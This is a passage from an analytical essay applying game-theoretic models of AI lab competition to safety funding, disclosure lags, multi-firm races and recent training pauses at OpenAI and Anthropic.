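The same table gives a reason to fund safety research. At a hazard of 0.07, racing is the only possible outcome for two firms when *g* is 0.5. If a funder could raise *g* to 0.8, pacing would become possible, because a firm would give up only a fifth of its speed, instead of half, to keep pace with safety. At a hazard of 0.15, the same increase would rule out racing. Nobody would have to pay the labs to slow down or check their speed before paying them.

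More funding might not be enough. In the middle column, labs that expect each other to race will still do so. The assumption of a constant hazard also overstates the case for funding, because it makes both cutoffs fall to zero as *g* approaches 1. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that starts at zero and grows in proportion to the gap between capability and safety. Faster safety research still favours pacing in this version, but it also makes racing less dangerous by slowing the growth of that gap, so racing can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

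The model also takes the speed of safety as given. Real labs do much of the safety research themselves, so they might cut their own spending on it when a grant arrives, as the firms in Tsoy's analysis do. A grant that also helped improve capabilities could raise a racing lab's top speed along with the speed of safety.

The length of a useful pause also depends on *g*. If capability is one year of racing ahead of safety and *g* is 0.5, safety needs two years to catch up. A six-week pause would close three weeks of that gap, and an 11-day pause would close less than one week. Existing AI systems remain dangerous during the wait. If the gap is too large, two tied firms in the model would rather keep racing than wait, so a plan to start pacing only once the danger is obvious could fail. The danger also depends on the more capable firm, so the gap starts growing again if a rival overtakes the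 paused lab.

### Hidden progress

A lab can respond to a rival's speed only if it can observe that speed. Outsiders know roughly what a released model can do, but a lab may have a much stronger one it hasn't released. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and releasing it. A firm that promises to pace can then race in secret for the length of the lag. If the lag is one year and *g* is 0.5, the firm gains a lead equal to six months of racing before its rival finds out.

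When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With *g* at 0.5, the same values for *α* and *β*, and firms that discount future profits at a rate of 0.4 a year, their formula gives these limits:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | About 5 months |
| 0.15 | About 15 months |
| 0.20 | About 39 months |

Pacing does not last at a hazard below 0.10, even with immediate disclosure. Above 0.25, it can last regardless of the disclosure lag. Secrecy does the most damage between these values, where the labs have only just enough reason to cooperate.

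Musk suggested that labs continue their research but withhold the results from the public. That might reduce misuse, but it would lengthen the lag and make every rival's promise harder to believe. Anthropic's pause on releasing new models has the same drawback, although it matters less while the company is also delaying training.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag. The present arrangement does this only partly. METR publishes its risk assessments, but Anthropic treats details of its compute and training as commercially sensitive. METR could help by confirming each month that a delayed training run had not begun, without revealing any designs.

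OpenAI has instead chosen to report its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI considers it the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ. This is closer to what a rival needs to know. But OpenAI calculates the figure with its own internal code, so outsiders can't check it, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses some gains in reasoning. An evaluator with access to several labs could run the same calculation at each.

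### More firms, less safety

Frontier AI has more than two competitors, which probably makes pacing harder. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled a race among firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In their model, each additional firm leads the others to spend a larger share on speed, so AI arrives sooner and the chance of catastrophe rises, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

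Firms in this model may keep racing even after the expected value of winning has become negative, because dropping out wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe and staying in gives them a chance at the prize. But a firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly leads its competitors to slow down too. Amodei's hopes for a race to the top depend on a similar effect, which also gives labs a reason to want evaluators who can vouch for them.

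With more firms, more promises also have to hold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the most capable firm determines the danger, so a single defector with a strong enough AI system could undo the others' restraint.

Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues suggest that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. This would be hard to reconcile with competition policy, and it would favour the companies now asking for a slowdown. Under their model, those requests could also have an innocent explanation, since a firm may want rules that bind everyone because it would like to be more careful but can't do so alone without falling behind. OpenAI makes this argument for common standards, saying they would keep careful developers from losing ground, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits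 on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

### Is restraint already rising and falling?

OpenAI paused training after an incident, resumed, then paused and resumed again after a second incident. This resembles the environmental cycle described earlier, in which damage encourages people to cooperate and good conditions then tempt them to stop.

OpenAI's pause resembles the environmental cycle less than it first appears to, because OpenAI said it restarted in October after repairing the flaws its agents had found, not because good conditions had made caution unnecessary. Restarting after repairs doesn't mean a company has become less committed to safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm also stops and restarts while following the same plan throughout. Evidence for the environmental cycle would require OpenAI to relax its new safeguards during a quiet period, which it had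 not reported doing by the end of October.

Anthropic's delay also fits the cycle poorly, since Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused it. The memory of the summer could still have influenced the decision, as could the prospect of more capable models, which would make labs more cautious over time even without a cycle.

Five months is too short to choose between these explanations. There were only two restarts, both at one company and within about five weeks, and Anthropic's delay hadn't ended by early December. Labs also decide which pauses to announce, so an apparent increase might only mean they had become more eager to publicise them.

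Anthropic has said it will wait beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its security by then. Google's newer models will have made waiting a greater competitive disadvantage than it was in November, so Anthropic's decision will offer limited evidence of whether it keeps such a commitment when doing so is harder.
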